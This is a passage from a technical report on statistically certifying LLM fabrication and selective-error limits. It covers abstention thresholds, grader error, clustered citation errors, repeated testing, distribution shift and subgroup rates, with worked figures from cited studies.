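Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using the variation among ten sampled answers as the uncertainty score. They split each set of questions in half at random 100 times, each time choosing a cut-off on one half and measuring errors on the other. On TriviaQA, with a 10% limit on selective error, the average selective error was between 8.6% and 9.2%, depending on the model. Coverage ranged from 52% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, to 99.9% for Qwen2.5-14B.

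A 5% limit was harder to meet. Qwen2.5-3B had no acceptable cut-off in 34 of the 100 divisions, and Vicuna-7B had none in 99. With Hoeffding's bound instead, a simpler formula that is more cautious when errors are rare, six of the seven models had no acceptable cut-off for the 5% limit in any division. Showing an error rate below 1% with Hoeffding's bound would take almost 15,000 error-free answers instead of 299.

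If the procedure finds an acceptable cut-off in only a few divisions of the data, those cut-offs may have passed by luck. On a set of common-sense questions, the procedure found an acceptable cut-off for Vicuna-13B at the 5% error limit in only 14 of 100 divisions, and in those 14 the model's average error on the other half of the data was 5.5%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which counts the 86 divisions without a cut-off as successes.

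The proof also does not fully cover these experiments. It divides the allowed chance of error among the cut-offs, but Dong and Shinnou used the full allowance for each one. They call this fixed-sequence testing, but that method normally stops at the first cut-off that fails, and their published algorithm continues through the whole list.

### Citations of Islamic texts

Language models sometimes misquote the Qur'an and the Hadiths, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to detect and correct such errors. Entrants had to label every quotation and could not abstain.

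In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin added the option to abstain. They collected seven outputs for each quotation, some from published results and some from their own runs of models from different families. The more the outputs disagreed with the majority, the higher the uncertainty score, and the system abstained when the score passed a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, they split the labelled data 60/40 and used a Clopper–Pearson bound corrected for the number of cut-offs they tried.

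When the model left 14% of quotations unlabeled, its accuracy on the rest exceeded the competition leaderboard score that the researchers used as a reference. When it left 44% unlabeled, its accuracy on the rest reached 94%, so about 53 of every 100 quotations were labeled correctly and 3 incorrectly. The labels for the competition's final test were not public, so these results come from the development data and can't be compared directly with other entries.

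The bound supported cut-offs at around 44% abstention, but the error limit it certifies must be higher than the 6% observed. The 95% upper bound would be 11.5% if the 6% came from 100 labelled quotations and 8.1% if it came from 500, before any correction for trying several cut-offs.

A 6% error rate may still be too high for scripture, because Rushdi and colleagues regard an invented sacred text as worse than an ordinary hallucination. At that rate, the accepted labels have a positive penalized score only if the error penalty *L* is below about 16. Disagreement between models also fails to reveal errors that all seven share, which could happen if their training data contained the same popular misquotation.

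### Grader error

If a grader misses one fabrication in five, a true fabrication rate of 1% appears as an observed rate of 0.8%. To show that the true rate is below 1%, the tester has to show that the observed rate is below 0.8%, which takes 373 answers with no detected fabrications instead of 299.

False alarms have the opposite effect. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adjust the limit for both. If the grader flags a share *h* of fabrications and a share *f* of sound answers, a limit α on the true rate becomes a limit on the share of answers flagged:

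*a* = *f* + (*h* − *f*) × α.

With *h* = 80%, *f* = 2% and α = 1%, the adjusted limit is 2.78%. If the limit stayed at 1%, a model that never fabricated anything would almost certainly fail a large test, because the grader would flag about 2% of its answers.

The tester has to estimate *h* and *f* from answers that people have also checked, and those estimates are uncertain. Feng and colleagues therefore subtract a margin. For 95% confidence, the share of flagged answers must be below

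*a* − 1.645 × √[ *a*(1 − *a*)/*N* + α²*h*(1 − *h*)/*m*₁ + (1 − α)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ ],

where *N* is the number of answers graded by machine, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of fabricated and sound answers that people checked.

Suppose a machine grades 10,000 answers and people check another 1,000, of which 10 are fabricated. The pass mark is then 1.98%. The grader would flag about 2% of a perfect model's answers, so a perfect model would fail more often than not. Here, 299 human labels alone would be a better test. Feng and colleagues prove that adding machine grades helps only if the grader is good enough. If the grader flagged only 0.5% of sound answers, the pass mark would be 0.84%, and a perfect model would usually pass.

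It takes less work to have a person recheck every flagged answer, so that the only remaining grading errors are fabrications the grader misses. To estimate how many it misses, the tester can plant 100 known fabrications among the answers, which must be as hard to spot as real ones. If the grader finds 80, its true hit rate could be as low as 72%, so the test needs about 415 answers with no confirmed fabrication. The human work is preparing the 100 planted examples and rechecking perhaps eight answers. Because the hit rate and the fabrication rate each have a 95% bound, the combined confidence is only about 90%.

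Corrected estimates can also be too imprecise for strict limits. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. When this grader accepts 30% of a model's answers, estimating the model's accuracy to within a range 10 percentage points wide takes about 200 human labels. That precision might be enough to compare two weak models, but not to show a fabrication rate below 1%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another way to combine a few human labels with many machine grades, using assumed limits on how unreliable the grader is.

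Graders can abstain too. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain grader searches the web and, if it is still uncertain, flags the case for a person. The experiments left out the flagged cases, and no person graded them. A release test that did the same would measure only the easy-to-grade cases, so it should include human verdicts on the rest. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an example from the statistical software library MAPIE, shows the trade-off with simulated grades. When the grader abstained on 8% of answers, 87% of the answers it marked as hallucinated were hallucinated, compared with 81% when it never abstained.

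Random grading mistakes can make a system more cautious. When Salem and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels at random, coverage for the model Qwen3-4B fell from 85% to 9%, and the system never exceeded its error limit. This happened because most of the original answers were right, so most of the reversed labels marked right answers as wrong. A grader that mainly misses fabrications would instead push the threshold in the unsafe direction.

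### Errors clustered within documents

The figure of 299 holds only if answers are independent, but citations in the same document often fail together. In the earlier example of clustering, 1% of citations are invented on average, and all of them are in 5% of the documents. If a tester checks all 30 citations in each of ten documents, the chance of finding no invented ones is about 60%, compared with about 5% if the 300 citations were independent.

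The simplest remedy is to check one randomly chosen citation from each of 299 documents. This requires no more labels but many more documents, which a model can usually produce easily.

If the tester needs several citations from each document, the sample has to be larger. A standard approximation multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of citations checked per document and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same document, from 0 to 1. With ten citations per document and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the test needs about 570 citations from 57 documents. The tester would have to estimate ρ from earlier results, which is difficult when errors are rare.

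Setting the limit per document avoids the problem if the documents are independent. Showing that fewer than 5% of documents contain an invented source requires 59 documents without one. If each has 30 citations, that means checking 1,770.

### Repeated testing

As with a veto, repeated attempts give a model more chances to pass by luck. A model with a true fabrication rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-answer test once, a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts and a 40% chance in ten. Making small changes to the model between attempts does not solve this, since each new version could also pass by luck.

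Extending a test after a bad result also weakens it. Suppose a tester finds one fabrication in 299 answers and continues to 473, the number required when one fabrication is allowed. Each test is valid alone, but a model with a true fabrication rate of 1% has about a 7.6% chance of passing at least one of them.

A developer can correct for repeated attempts by fixing their number in advance and dividing the 5% among them. With three attempts, each needs 408 clean answers, so using all three could take 1,224 labels. Each attempt also needs new questions, because a developer who has seen the old ones may have tuned the model to them. The same correction applies when a company tests several models and releases whichever passes.

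Trying many answer thresholds is another form of repeated testing. With a 5% error limit, a single threshold needs 59 answers without an error, while each of 50 thresholds needs 135. Salem and colleagues' single-threshold method exceeded its limit in 9% to 11% of trials, although the guarantee allowed 5%. They attribute this to the small number of labelled questions, about 586, but they also tried 100 thresholds without correcting for the number, which may explain part of the excess. Some of it could also be chance variation in the questions used to measure the errors.

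### Changes after release

A valid test may no longer apply if users start asking harder questions. Salem and colleagues set a threshold on an equal mix of easy, medium and hard science questions, with a 10% limit on selective error. They then raised the share of hard questions to half. Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 32% and Gemma-3-4B in 15%.

Part of this could have come from defining a hard question as one on which the tested model itself was uncertain. But the three models still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials when difficulty was based on another model's uncertainty.

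Changing the prompt can do as much harm as changing the questions. When Salem and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its selective error rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold brought the error down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

An organisation can detect such changes by regularly grading a random sample of released answers. Each check takes at least 59 labels for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. The organisation should also repeat the test before it changes the model, the prompt or the documents the system searches.

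If a check fails, the organisation needs new labelled questions to reset the threshold. Salem and colleagues tested how many are needed by moving Llama-3.1-8B from one set of multiple-choice questions to another, with a 10% error limit. With 25 labels from the new set, no threshold qualified, because showing that the model meets the limit takes at least 29 answers, even if all are correct. Coverage was 28% with 50 labels, 56% with 100 and 68% with 250, but only 70% with 500.

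### Averages that hide a failing group

Suppose 95% of a medical model's answers concern adults and 5% concern children, and the model fabricates in 0.5% of the answers about adults and 8% of those about children. The overall fabrication rate is just under 0.9%, within a 1% limit. A random test of 299 answers would include only about 15 about children, and even if all 15 were correct, the true fabrication rate for answers about children could be as high as 18%.

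The remedy is to test each group separately, which requires many more answers. With ten groups and a 1% limit, each group needs 299 clean answers, or 2,990 in total. To have 95% confidence that all ten groups meet the limit, the tester has to divide the 5% chance of error among them. Each group then needs 528 clean answers, or 5,280 in total. With a 5% limit and the same confidence, the total would be 1,040.

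A developer can also set a separate answer threshold for each group. Salem and colleagues' method does this and corrects for the number of groups. A group too small to have its own threshold uses that of a broader group. On the science questions, grouped by difficulty, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B never exceeded the 10% limit in 500 trials. But coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B.

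Most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues made a single threshold strict enough to match the group method's coverage, it protected the groups about as well in most cases. The group method's advantage is that it finds a safe level of coverage from the labelled data, whereas they had to set the single threshold using the level the group method had already found.

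Using a broader group's threshold for a small group does not show that the small group meets the limit. If an organisation cannot collect enough labels for questions about children, it can exclude those questions from the release and send them to staff.
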